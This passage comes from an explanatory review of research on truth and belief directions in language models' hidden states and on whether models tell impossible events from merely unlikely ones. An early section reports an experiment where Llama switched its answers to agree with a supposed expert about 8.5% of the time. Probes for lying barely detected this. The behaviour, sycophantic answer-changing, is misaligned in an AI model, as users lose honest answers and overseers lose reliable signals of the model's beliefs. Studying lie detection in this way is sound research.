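| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong. | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong. |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of four types, half of them false, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. They took the ethical examples from an existing collection. They then trained logistic probes on hidden states from layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the tokens of each statement.

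Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type of statement it was trained on. The probes also transferred well to the other types. One trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. This is consistent with the failures on arithmetic, because even the logical statements here, such as 99 < 100, need very little working out.

The truth probes did poorly at detecting sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. To collect examples, the researchers asked Llama multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. Llama switched to the expert's answer about 8.5% of the time. The probes scored only about 0.55, barely better than guessing, at distinguishing these cases from ones where Llama kept its answer.

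But "lying" may be the wrong word for some of these cases. The researchers took the model's first answer as its true belief. A student may sincerely change their mind when a physics professor disagrees with them about a physics question, and a probe for belief should then detect no lie. Llama was less likely to switch its answer when it had been confident at first, which is to be expected whether the cause was persuasion or flattery.

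In the other test, called expectation-inverted lying, the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Since the user expected falsehoods, the researchers counted a true statement as the lie. A probe trained with these labels and tested on the five ordinary types had an AUROC of about 0.28, so it usually ranked true and false statements in the wrong order.

Some reversal makes sense if the hidden states still encoded literal truth during the pretence. The training labels marked true statements as lies, so the probe would have learned the truth direction with the wrong sign. But if the encoding had been unchanged, the result should have been near 0, and ordinary truth probes applied to the pretence should have been clearly reversed. Those probes instead performed close to chance. The prompt seems to have weakened or displaced the encoding of truth without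 removing it.

### Is there one general truth direction?

When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each as the best probe trained on that domain alone. They conclude that a general direction existed and that the narrower probes had failed to recover it. Poor transfer indeed doesn't show that a model has separate codes for truth. For example, a probe trained on affirmative statements can fail on negations even though t_G would have worked for both.

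But a direction that works for every type of statement need not be a common code either. Suppose truth about cities shows up only in the first number of a hidden state, and truth about triangles only in the second. The sum of the two numbers then classifies both kinds of statement, even though the model represents their truth separately. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility. The joint labels also stand for more than one property, so "truth" is a loose name for a direction that fits them all: for the five basic types the labels mark truth, for sycophancy they mark whether the model kept its answer, and under the pretence, true statements count as lies.

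The researchers ran two further experiments to find directions that work in many domains, a few, or only one. In the first, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which the model lies about insider trading. In the second, they removed the general directions, then those shared by smaller groups of domains, and still found directions that worked in one domain and were near chance elsewhere.

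In the second, they erased everything a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth. Probes for the remaining types still worked perfectly on their own type, but transferred to only some of the other domains. When the researchers fitted a simple model to all the transfers and failures, it gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. This suggests several overlapping codes, which is roughly what the researchers mean by a spectrum.

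Earlier researchers had argued for separate notions of truth partly because truth directions from different tasks lie at nearly right angles. Ying and colleagues show that angles are a poor guide here. Each hidden state in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, but their data varied along fewer than 100 dimensions, so most of the angle reflects noise. They compare two probes by

similarity(w_A, w_B) = w_A · Σw_B / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)),

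where Σ is a table of how the numbers in the test hidden states vary together. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. The 98% is less surprising than it looks. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely match those of an accurate probe will be accurate too. The result is still a good reason to distrust claims that rest on right angles alone.

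### Steering with truth

Ying and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect answers. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured

diff = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

in Llama 3.1 8B before and after adding a direction at layer 15. Directions specific to one domain raised the difference by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07.

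These effects are small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05, and a change of −0.07 multiplies it by about 0.93. The effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer and very small where it favoured the wrong one, so steering changed the model's confidence in its answer more than it changed which answer the model favoured.

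The general direction may have done harm because it came partly from the sycophancy data, which has little to do with factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Still, the broadest direction failed the causal test, and the narrower ones that passed did so only weakly. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for changing what it does.

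Post-training also appears to affect how the codes relate. In a separate comparison with slightly different probes, probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional types reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama models, but only 0.62 (70B) and 0.59 (8B) in the chat versions. The researchers think this separation may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. The same change appeared in two Qwen models only when the researchers constrained the probes more tightly, so the finding is not very robust.

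### Statements that are neither true nor false

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) object that a probe with two labels must classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has no information either way. They added a third class of statements containing invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

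The two-label probes could abstain when the evidence did not clearly favour one label, but they still often classified statements about invented places confidently as true or false. A three-label probe did much better. It combined classifiers for "true or not", "false or not" and "neither or not", and it used all the tokens in a sentence instead of only the last.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the direction for "true" is not the exact opposite of the direction for "false", and conclude that the two are not ends of a single axis. Part of this follows from having three classes. If the hidden states formed three clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the directions that pick out each corner from the other two would be 120 degrees apart, not 180. The finding does establish that the invented statements do not lie halfway between true and false, and that the models encode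 something else about them.

The model may be representing only unfamiliarity, since every statement in the third class contains names it has never seen. That would not be a representation of impossibility, because there could perhaps be a city called Staakess.

Their steering results were more encouraging than those of Ying and colleagues. They stopped the model just before the last word, as in "The city of Riga is in", and moved the hidden state along a truth direction. They compared the effect on the correct country with the effect on a random continuation of the same length. The difference, divided by the scatter in the measurements, was 0.44 for their "true" direction, 0.41 for Bürger's and 0.16 for the difference-of-means direction. So truth directions affect answers to some extent, and better methods find directions with larger effects.

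The third class can include statements about fictional places, which a model may have learned a great deal about. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared statements about invented names with statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Each of 21 models received a prompt containing 100 statements of one kind and was then asked whether an ordinary true statement was true, false or neither. A retraction is a true statement that the model called true without the 100 added statements but not with them.

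A hundred sentences about invented cities such as Staakess made a typical model retract about half of its earlier claims about real cities. The median retraction rate was 0.51 or 0.53, depending on how the researchers had made up the names. With cities from works of fiction, the rate was 0.27, or 0.17 when the researchers used only statements that are correct within the fiction.

When the researchers instead retrained probes with the invented or fictional statements labelled "true", retractions stayed below 2% for cities and below 8% for word meanings. These low rates show that a classifier can group real truths with invented claims and still classify the real ones as true. But only the labels changed in this experiment, and the hidden states came from statements without the hundred sentences in front of them. The results therefore don't establish whether the models' inner beliefs stay the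 same when the confusing prompt changes their answers.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured how a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. Their example is a model that accepts "Oslo is in Norway" but has not ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden". They define the stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = the share of other statements x, among those the model does not disbelieve, for which Pr(P | x) stays above a threshold.

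Pr(P | x) was estimated by probing the hidden states of sentences of the form "Given x, P". Across 12 models, the median average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines. By itself, the probability that a probe gave to a belief explained less than half of the variation in the belief's stability.

The researchers then compared pairs of beliefs with similar probabilities by having a simulated user challenge both. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in the less stable belief changed more on average. But most of the 36 results were too uncertain to rule out no difference, and only 11 were clearly positive.

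Hardly any of the probabilities were exactly coherent, but most were close, with typical corrections between 1.5 and 6.2 percentage points. This somewhat supports treating these codes as belief-like in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, where coherence is a matter of degree. However, the model always accepts the condition x or is undecided about it, so the experiment does not test what the model would infer from a condition it takes to be false. Those are the cases that matter most for possibility.

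### False and impossible

"A triangle has four sides" cannot be true, whereas "Paris is in Germany" is false but could have been true if history had put the border elsewhere. The data of Ying and colleagues contain both kinds of falsehood and give them the same label. A probe that learned to recognise false definitions, including four-sided triangles, then separated true from false empirical statements with an AUROC of 0.99. This is strong evidence that the model represents truth in a general way, but no evidence that it distinguishes what is impossible from what is only false, because the probe gives low scores to both.

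The directions that work only for definitions do not mark impossibility either. They separate true definitions from false ones, but a direction for impossibility would have to separate false statements that could not be true, such as a triangle having four sides, from those that could, such as Paris being in Germany. The hidden states may contain such a direction, but a probe trained on the labels "true" and "false" could reach a perfect score without using it.

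## Do a model's probabilities separate impossible events from unlikely ones?

The simplest way to test whether a model distinguishes impossible events from unlikely ones is to compare the probabilities it assigns to descriptions of each. On average, the models that researchers have tested assign lower probabilities to descriptions of impossible events. But word frequency and topic also affect the probabilities, often more strongly, and it is easy to find cases where the description of an impossible event gets a higher probability than that of an unlikely one.

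### Why the distinction is hard to read from text

A model trained on text learns how often people write about events, which can differ from how often those events happen. Honest reports contain few examples of either impossible or extremely unlikely events. People also rarely write down what everyone takes for granted, but they write a great deal about the unusual. This tendency, called reporting bias, makes unlikely events look more common in text than they are. Fiction also often describes impossible events. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives the example of a wizard plucking a scale from "his fire-breathing", where the obvious next word is "dragon".

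Word frequency and association also make it harder to separate impossible events from unlikely ones. An experiment described in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) uses four possible endings for the sentence "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the surprisal of the last word, in bits, is the sum of three parts: how rare the word is in general, a reduction if it is associated with cures and diseases, and a penalty if the event is impossible.

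| Last word | Rarity | Association | Impossibility | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 12 | −6 | 0 | 6 |
| medication | 15 | −7 | +3 | 11 |
| guest | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| stamp | 14 | 0 | +3 | 17 |

In this imaginary model, "medication" is two bits less surprising than "guest", and so four times as probable, even though a guest could discover a cure and a medication could not. The model does penalise impossibility. Without the penalty, "medication" would be 32 times as probable as "guest". If "man", with a rarity of 8, replaced "guest", the possible sentence would be more probable than the impossible one, although men are no more able than guests to discover cures.

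The usual remedy is to compare sentences that differ as little as possible. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* formally justifies this method for grammar. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people write about one moon more often than about several. Comparing "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges" avoids this problem because both sentences convey the same message.

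Whether an event could happen depends on the message itself, so a sentence describing a possible event and one describing an impossible event always convey different messages. People may express one message more often than the other for many reasons, and careful matching of the sentences can rule out only some of them.

### Four modal categories

Hu and colleagues divide event descriptions into four modal categories. Chilling a drink using ice is probable. Using snow is improbable because few people do it, though nothing prevents it. Using fire is impossible because it conflicts with the laws of nature, though one can imagine a world where fire cools things. Chilling a drink using yesterday is inconceivable because yesterday is not the kind of thing anyone could use to chill a drink in any world.

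Inconceivable is not quite the same as logically impossible. "Married bachelor" contradicts itself, but both words describe people, and the contradiction appears only when someone combines their meanings. None of the four categories is specifically for such cases. The boundary between snow and fire matters most for the claim of Chomsky and colleagues, because their example of the apple and gravity is about physical law.

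### Early tests with swapped words

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) made the first large comparison in *Event knowledge in large language models*. They tested five models, the largest with 30 billion weights, on pairs of sentences. In most pairs, the second sentence was the first with two nouns swapped, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so word frequency can't favour either. A model was correct if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher score.

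| Pair | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 1.00 | 0.93–0.98 |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 0.95 | 0.74–0.84 |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 0.99 | 0.86–0.93 |

The models were nearly perfect on pairs in which one event was impossible and clearly worse when it was only unlikely. People scored perfectly on the pairs with an impossible event, partly because the researchers excluded participants who did not rate the possible events in those pairs clearly above the impossible ones. Reporting bias may explain part of the gap in the models' performance. If people write about unlikely events out of proportion to how often they happen, a model will overestimate their probability, whereas hardly anybody writes about an impossible event like a laptop buying a teacher.

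But each of these pairs compares an ordinary event with either an impossible or an unlikely one, so none compares an unlikely event with an impossible one. Kauf and colleagues made that comparison across the whole collection. On a scale from 0 to 1, impossible sentences scored 0.13 lower on average than unlikely ones. In human ratings of plausibility, the difference was 0.37.

The models' scores for possible and impossible sentences overlapped so much that no single threshold would have separated them well. The average difference was only 0.19, compared with 0.78 for people, because a sentence with rare words scored low whichever order its nouns were in. The models' scores were also fairly inconsistent when the researchers replaced words with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer". The correlation between scores for the two versions was between 0.27 and 0.56 for the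 models, compared with 0.90 for people.

Models may also achieve high accuracy on impossible events by learning which kinds of noun go with each verb. The subject of "bought" is nearly always a person or an organisation. A model could learn this from text and assign a low probability to a laptop buying something, without encoding anything about what laptops can do. Kauf and colleagues suggest harder tests, such as "She gave birth to her mother" and "The man was killed twice", where every noun is of the right kind but the event is still impossible.

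### Snow, fire and yesterday

Hu and colleagues compared unlikely and impossible events directly. They wrote 70 items, each with one beginning and four endings, one for each modal category. For "baking a cake inside", the endings were "an oven", "an airfryer", "a freezer" and "a sigh". They asked 149 people to sort the descriptions into the four categories, with the inconceivable category labeled "nonsense". They also asked 50 people to rate how likely each event was.

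| Category | Chilling a drink using | Sorted as intended | Likelihood (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

Most disagreements were about neighbouring categories. People called 36% of the improbable events probable and 24% of the impossible ones nonsense. They disagreed less about whether an event was improbable or impossible, with 7% of answers crossing that boundary in one direction and 12% in the other.

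People had little trouble sorting impossible events from inconceivable ones, although the likelihood ratings for the two were statistically indistinguishable. So people evidently don't tell them apart by judging one to be more likely. They may instead notice that the description of an inconceivable event is malformed, much as a computer program rejects a request for the square root of the word "dog".

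Hu and colleagues then measured the surprisal of each ending, averaged over its tokens, in three versions of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, with between 124 million and 70 billion weights. In all five models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings, and was highest for ungrammatical ones such as "chilling a drink using onto". Whether ungrammatical endings rank highest depends on the sentences, since Leivada and colleagues found higher surprisal for semantically odd phrases than for ungrammatical ones. After an adjustment for how common the endings were, the increase from improbable to impossible was 0.87 in the smallest model and 1.40 in the largest. In the largest model, this was slightly more than the increase of 1.16 from probable to improbable.

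The researchers also tried a method with no neural network, which finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens and counts what comes next. With this method, the step from improbable to impossible was only 0.10, which could easily be chance. The other two steps between the four categories, 0.38 and 0.39, narrowly missed statistical significance.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the networks' success does not come simply from which words occur together. The baseline does make it unlikely that the networks were only repeating phrases from their training text. But it counts exact sequences, so it misses that "detergent" often appears a sentence or two away from "washing". A network can learn such associations without learning what gets hair clean. In the published examples, the improbable ending is often a natural substitute for the probable one,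 such as detergent for shampoo or a boulder for a hammer. The impossible ending often has little to do with the activity, such as a rainbow for washing hair or a leaf for smashing a pumpkin. Association could therefore account for some of the difference in probability.

The researchers also examined when these distinctions appear in training, using ten versions of OLMo-7B, an open model, saved between 2 billion and 2 trillion tokens. Ungrammatical endings separated from the rest first, and improbable and impossible endings separated from each other last. This late split suggests that the boundary most relevant to physical possibility is also one of the hardest to learn from text. Young children, too, often say that improbable events could not happen, though Hu and colleagues do not claim that models and children develop in the same way.

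### When the impossible sentence wins

Michaelov and colleagues designed their test to separate possibility from association. Each English sentence described a possible or impossible event and ended in a word related or unrelated to the topic. They ran 154 pairs for each comparison through dozens of base models. The table gives the share of pairs in which a model assigned the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would give 0.5.

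| Possible discoverer of the cure | Impossible discoverer | Llama 3.1 8B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 0.98 | 0.86–0.98 |
| patient (unlikely, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 0.97 | 0.87–0.99 |
| patient (unlikely, related) | medication (related) | 0.79 | 0.69–0.79 |
| guest (unlikely, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 0.79 | 0.68–0.85 |
| guest (unlikely, unrelated) | medication (related) | 0.31 | 0.17–0.43 |

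When the possible word was unrelated and the impossible one related, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability more than half the time. But when both words were related, or both unrelated, the models gave the possible sentence the higher probability about three-quarters of the time. As in the invented example, impossibility lowers a sentence's probability, but association can outweigh that effect.

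The results in Mandarin were even weaker. Accuracy was between 0.22 and 0.50 on the adversarial pairs, and only between 0.47 and 0.69 even when both words were unrelated. But there were only 57 pairs, and some are hard to judge. In one, a student who "hung the math problem" counts as possible and one who "restrained the math problem" counts as impossible.

Larger models did not do better on the adversarial pairs. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, at many points in training. Accuracy on the other comparisons generally rose during training, but accuracy on the adversarial pairs never rose above chance. Two of Google's Gemma 2 models scored 0.18 and 0.17, compared with 0.40 and 0.41 for their Gemma 1 predecessors. The researchers suggest that training on more text may make models rely more on association.

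Besides association, word frequency affected how well the models did. They did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that this may have confounded the results. Some of the errors may therefore reflect a preference for common words.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hu and colleagues kept the beginning of each description the same and accounted for word frequency, but they did not control for association, which probably favoured the possible endings in many items. Michaelov and colleagues chose pairs where association favoured the impossible ending. Both results can be right, because association usually favours possible events in ordinary text. A model that relies heavily on association will therefore predict well and tend to rank possible events above impossible ones.

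The definition of "impossible" also differs between the studies. In every impossible sentence used by Michaelov and colleagues, a lifeless thing fills a role that requires a living one. Hu and colleagues would class a medication that discovers a cure as inconceivable. This makes the failures more striking, since the models Hu and colleagues tested gave inconceivable events higher surprisal than impossible ones. But it also weakens the good results on pairs with equal association, because a model could get those right just by learning that "discovered by the" usually comes before a person.

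That explanation does not work for the cake in the freezer, because a freezer is an ordinary place to put a cake. A better test would use physical impossibilities like this one and control for association. Michaelov and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Jones and colleagues that comes close. In one item, a woman on a camping trip has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with leaves, which would work, or with water, which would not. "Leaves" and "water" are about equally related to the story. BERT and RoBERTa, two early models, did not consistently give the possible version a higher probability, but GPT-3 did on average. However, Jones and colleagues did not report how many items GPT-3 got right.

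### Later models and harder examples

In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), Lepori, Hu and colleagues repeated several of these comparisons with models from the Llama 3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma 2 families. Probabilities worked well for the swapped sentences about teachers and laptops but failed systematically on the adversarial pairs.

Lepori and colleagues also used sentences that other psychologists had asked adults to classify as possible or impossible. They fitted a simple statistical model that used the probabilities from Gemma 2 9B to predict the share of people who would say "possible". They give these examples:

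| Someone is about to … | Predicted from probability | People |
|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| clean a road | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| clean a cloud | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The prediction barely changes between "hours", "days" and "years", which are all common words that fit the sentence. People's answers change completely, because they know roughly how long anyone can go without sleep. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often probability fails this badly.

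Nearly all the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small. No one knows whether the probabilities of the strongest current models have the same weaknesses. This may be hard to check because developers increasingly restrict access to the probabilities.

### Is string probability a good measure of possibility?

The best argument for using probabilities is that they don't depend on a model's ability to follow instructions. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) compared probabilities with direct questions, such as which of two sentences is more plausible, in base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 billion weights. Probabilities gave accuracies of 0.93 to 0.97 on impossible events and 0.71 to 0.82 on unlikely ones, much as in the earlier tests. Two models, Falcon and MPT, did no better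 than chance with any of the questions. The instruction-tuned version of the third, Mistral, scored 0.84 on unlikely events with one wording and 0.50 with another. Today's assistants would probably answer such questions far better, but the experiment shows that a model's answers can be much less accurate than its probabilities.

The main argument against using probabilities to separate impossible events from unlikely ones is that a good text predictor should sometimes give an impossible event a high probability. In the same study, Kauf and colleagues tested sentences such as "The girl had a little beak". In at least 90% of cases, the models gave the odd word ("beak") a higher probability after a sentence that explained it than after one that did not. In this example, the explanation was that the girl had dressed as a canary for Halloween. Other researchers have found similar effects with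 a story about a peanut that falls in love. A model that always gave such events low probabilities would predict stories less accurately, and it would not understand physics any better.

So a model may encode that medications don't discover things and still give "medication" a higher probability than "guest", because the topic makes the word likely. Lepori and colleagues found some support for this possibility, since the hidden states of their larger models reliably separated the same adversarial pairs.

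## Is impossibility encoded inside models apart from low probability and falsehood?

String probability reduces everything a model has computed about a sentence to one number. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so it could keep the impossibility of an event apart from the rarity of the words that describe it. Finding such a code is difficult because impossibility rarely comes alone. Descriptions of impossible events are false, they are usually improbable as text, and many of them sound odd. Four invented sentences pull these properties apart:

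| Sentence | Possible? | True? | Sounds odd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. | yes | yes | no |
| Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. | yes | no | no |
| A dentist once posted a cabbage to a lighthouse. | yes | perhaps | yes |
| The machine ran for ten years without any source of energy. | no | no | no |

A code for impossibility would single out the sentence about the machine, while a code for falsehood would group that sentence with the one about Napoleon's victory, and a code for oddness would single out the one about the cabbage. There is good evidence that larger models have a code that reflects more than string probability, but it is less certain that this code also reflects more than falsehood and oddness.

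### How modal difference vectors work

The most thorough study is by Lepori and colleagues, who built their method on the items of Hu and colleagues, in which somebody chills a drink using ice, snow, fire or yesterday. To distinguish probable from impossible events, they paired sentences such as "Someone chilled a drink using ice" and "Someone chilled a drink using fire". They ran the two sentences through a model separately, saved the hidden state of the final full stop at one layer, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. The average of these differences over all the pairs is the modal difference vector:

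v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here n is the number of pairs, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the hidden states for the more ordinary and the less ordinary sentence in pair i. Because every sentence has a partner, v equals the difference between the means of the two categories, so this is the difference-of-means method again. There are six ways to choose two of the four modal categories, and each combination has its own vector.

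To classify a new pair, the researchers computed v · h for both sentences and checked whether the more ordinary one had the higher score. They chose each vector's layer by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the pairs and testing on that fifth. Then they recomputed the vector from all the pairs.

As an invented example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The ice sentence is at (6, 2) and the fire sentence at (4, 3), a difference of (2, −1). Baking a cake in an oven is at (1, 5) and baking it in a freezer at (−3, 4), a difference of (4, 1). The average of the two differences is v = (3, 0), so a sentence's score is three times its first number. If a bridge made of steel is at (2, 7) and one made of soup at (1, 8), they score 6 and 3, and the method ranks them correctly. But the impossible fire sentence scores 12, more than the possible steel sentence. Ranking the two sentences in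 a pair is easier than judging one sentence on its own, because whatever the two share, such as the topic of bridges, cancels out.

### Tests on other kinds of violation

Lepori and colleagues tested eleven models: four sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. In the sentences used to derive the vectors, impossible events break physical laws, and inconceivable events put something abstract where only a concrete thing makes sense. They then applied the same vectors to three other sets of sentences. One includes biological impossibilities, such as "Someone is about to be born with 2 wings." In the other two, inanimate things do what only living things can, such as a laptop buying a teacher or a microscope funding scientific research.

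The researchers compared the vectors with string probability, random directions and principal components. Principal components are the directions along which a model's hidden states for ordinary text vary most. Both kinds of direction were derived without using modal categories. For each comparison, the researchers used whichever of the first three principal components worked best on the original items.

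In the five models with at least 2 billion weights, the vectors' average accuracy at least matched that of string probability for every combination of categories in the new collections, and sometimes far exceeded it. The vectors were also more accurate than the other directions. The paper presents these accuracies as bar charts. An announcement from the researchers' university, Brown, titled *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026), gives a figure of roughly 85%, compared with 50% for guessing, for the hardest distinction, between improbable and impossible events, but doesn't specify which sentences the figure refers to.

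The best evidence that the vectors measure something other than string probability comes from the adversarial pairs, on which string probability failed. One such pair is "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" and "… by the microscope". "Microscope" is the word related to scientific research, but it is in the sentence that makes no sense. The vectors still separated such pairs reliably, as they did the swapped pairs about teachers and laptops.

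Together, the two tests make it less likely that a direction tracks only whether the last noun is a person. Such a direction would get the funding pairs right, since a traveler could fund research, but it would get the swapped pairs backwards, because the sentence about the laptop buying a teacher ends with a person. The principal components did well on the funding pairs and were not reliable on the swapped ones, so they may work roughly this way. The modal difference vectors passed both tests, but Lepori and colleagues used a different vector for each test, so each vector could still depend on its own shortcut.

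These successes also concern the wrong boundary for Chomsky's purposes, because Lepori and colleagues classify microscopes that fund research and laptops that buy teachers as inconceivable rather than impossible. Of the three new collections, only the one with the biological examples contains impossible events, so it provides the only evidence that the code that distinguishes snow from fire carries over to new sentences.

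### Model size and the order of the distinctions

Models with fewer than 2 billion weights did much worse on the new collections. Their vectors were worse than their string probabilities at telling probable events from inconceivable ones. Lepori and colleagues conclude that no single direction in these models reliably represents both abstract things in concrete roles and lifeless things in living roles.

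Models with fewer than 2 billion weights could already distinguish inconceivable events from the rest on the original items, so Brown University's report that the vectors start to emerge above that size is slightly misleading. At about 2 billion weights, the vectors work better on other kinds of sentence. Size may not be the only cause, because four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and learned from far less text than the others.

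On the original items, the distinctions appeared in the same order with increasing model size, in later layers, and with further training of OLMo-2-7B. Inconceivable events separated from the other categories first, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Hu and colleagues had found much the same order in surprisal.

The improbable and impossible sentences separate only in deeper layers, which suggests that the model first has to combine the word "fire" with the rest of the sentence. If the separation depended on that word alone, it should appear in early layers, because the word is available from the first layer on.

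### Clouds, hats and five years without sleep

The pair tests treat the researchers' labels as correct, but people often disagree about what is possible. Lepori and colleagues therefore tested whether the vectors could predict how people's answers divide. They gave each sentence three scores, one for each boundary between neighbouring categories, and used logistic regression to predict the share of answers in each category from these scores. They predicted the shares for each sentence using a regression fitted only on the other sentences. This analysis also tests the vectors on single sentences, where there is no paired sentence to cancel out the topic.

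The examples for Gemma 2 9B include the six sentences on which string probability failed badly. It had predicted that between 57% and 70% of people would call each event possible.

| Someone is about to … | Predicted from the vectors | People |
|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| clean a road | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| clean a cloud | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.67 | 0.53 |
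| stay awake for 5 years | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The prediction for the cloud is nearly right. The predictions for staying awake are in the right order, and the one for five days is appropriately uncertain. But the prediction for five years is 0.25, when only one person in twenty thought it possible. Gemma's hidden states evidently contain information about how long people can go without sleep, though the vectors recover it imperfectly.

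In the original items, the impossible ending is often less related to the activity than the improbable one, so a vector built from them might partly measure how well the words fit together. These rows also help with that problem. "Hours", "days" and "years" fit "stay awake" about equally well, so word association can't easily explain the steep fall. The word "years" could itself lower the score, and testing a sentence like "Someone is about to live abroad for 5 years" would help to rule that out. The six rows are also only illustrations.

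Over whole collections, the vectors' predictions were consistently closer to people's answers than the baselines' predictions. Having three scores instead of one could explain part of the advantage over string probability, but not all of it, because three scores from random directions or from principal components did worse than the vectors.

The vectors also better predicted which sentences people would disagree about. Brown University's example is someone cleaning the floor with a hat, which some people may consider impossible and others only unlikely. Michael Lepori said that where people were evenly split, the models also assigned roughly 50%. If so, the models' encoding is graded, unlike the researchers' labels, and its gradations resemble those in human judgments. This doesn't show that models arrive at them the way people do, because the researchers used people's answers to fit the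 regression that weighs the scores.

### Impossible or only odd?

Lepori and colleagues next compared the vectors with people's ratings of how likely the events in the original items are. They also used ratings of 2,000 varied sentences for properties such as how grammatical they are, how much sense they make and how easy they are to picture.

The vector separating probable from improbable events mostly tracked how likely people thought the event was. The vector separating improbable from impossible events did not track any one thing as clearly. It correlated with likelihood, but also with how easy a sentence is to picture, whether it makes sense and whether it is grammatical. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to know what the vector measures. One would expect the same pattern if the vector partly measured how odd a sentence sounds, since ungrammatical sentences sound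 odd whether or not they describe anything impossible.

The vector separating impossible sentences from inconceivable ones correlated with how easy a sentence is to picture and with whether it brings physical objects or places to mind. Lepori and colleagues suggest that imagination may separate the two categories for people as well, since one can picture a fire under a drink but not a yesterday. It seems at least as likely that the vector only distinguishes abstract nouns from concrete ones, because the inconceivable endings in the original items are abstract words like "yesterday" and "sigh".

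Hidden states certainly reflect how odd a sentence is, and even a very crude probe can detect this. In *In Machina N400*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) ran 1,520 sentences through Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights. The sentences came in pairs such as "The baker near the school bakes bread" and "The baker near the school bakes sunlight". At each layer, they gave the probe only the average of all the numbers in a sentence's hidden states. The probe did no better than chance in the early layers but reached an AUROC of 0.72 at layer 22 of 32. A probe that can use every number separately has much more information, so a researcher who contrasts impossible sentences with ordinary ones can easily end up measuring oddness rather than impossibility.

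However, models do not encode every kind of defect in the same way. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes probes that detect grammatical errors nearly as accurately in implausible sentences as in plausible ones. If the probes were detecting oddness in general, they should have had trouble with sentences that were grammatical but absurd. So models can represent ungrammaticality separately from implausibility, and they may represent impossibility separately too. To find out, researchers would need to test whether probes can distinguish impossible events described in natural wording from events that are odd but possible.

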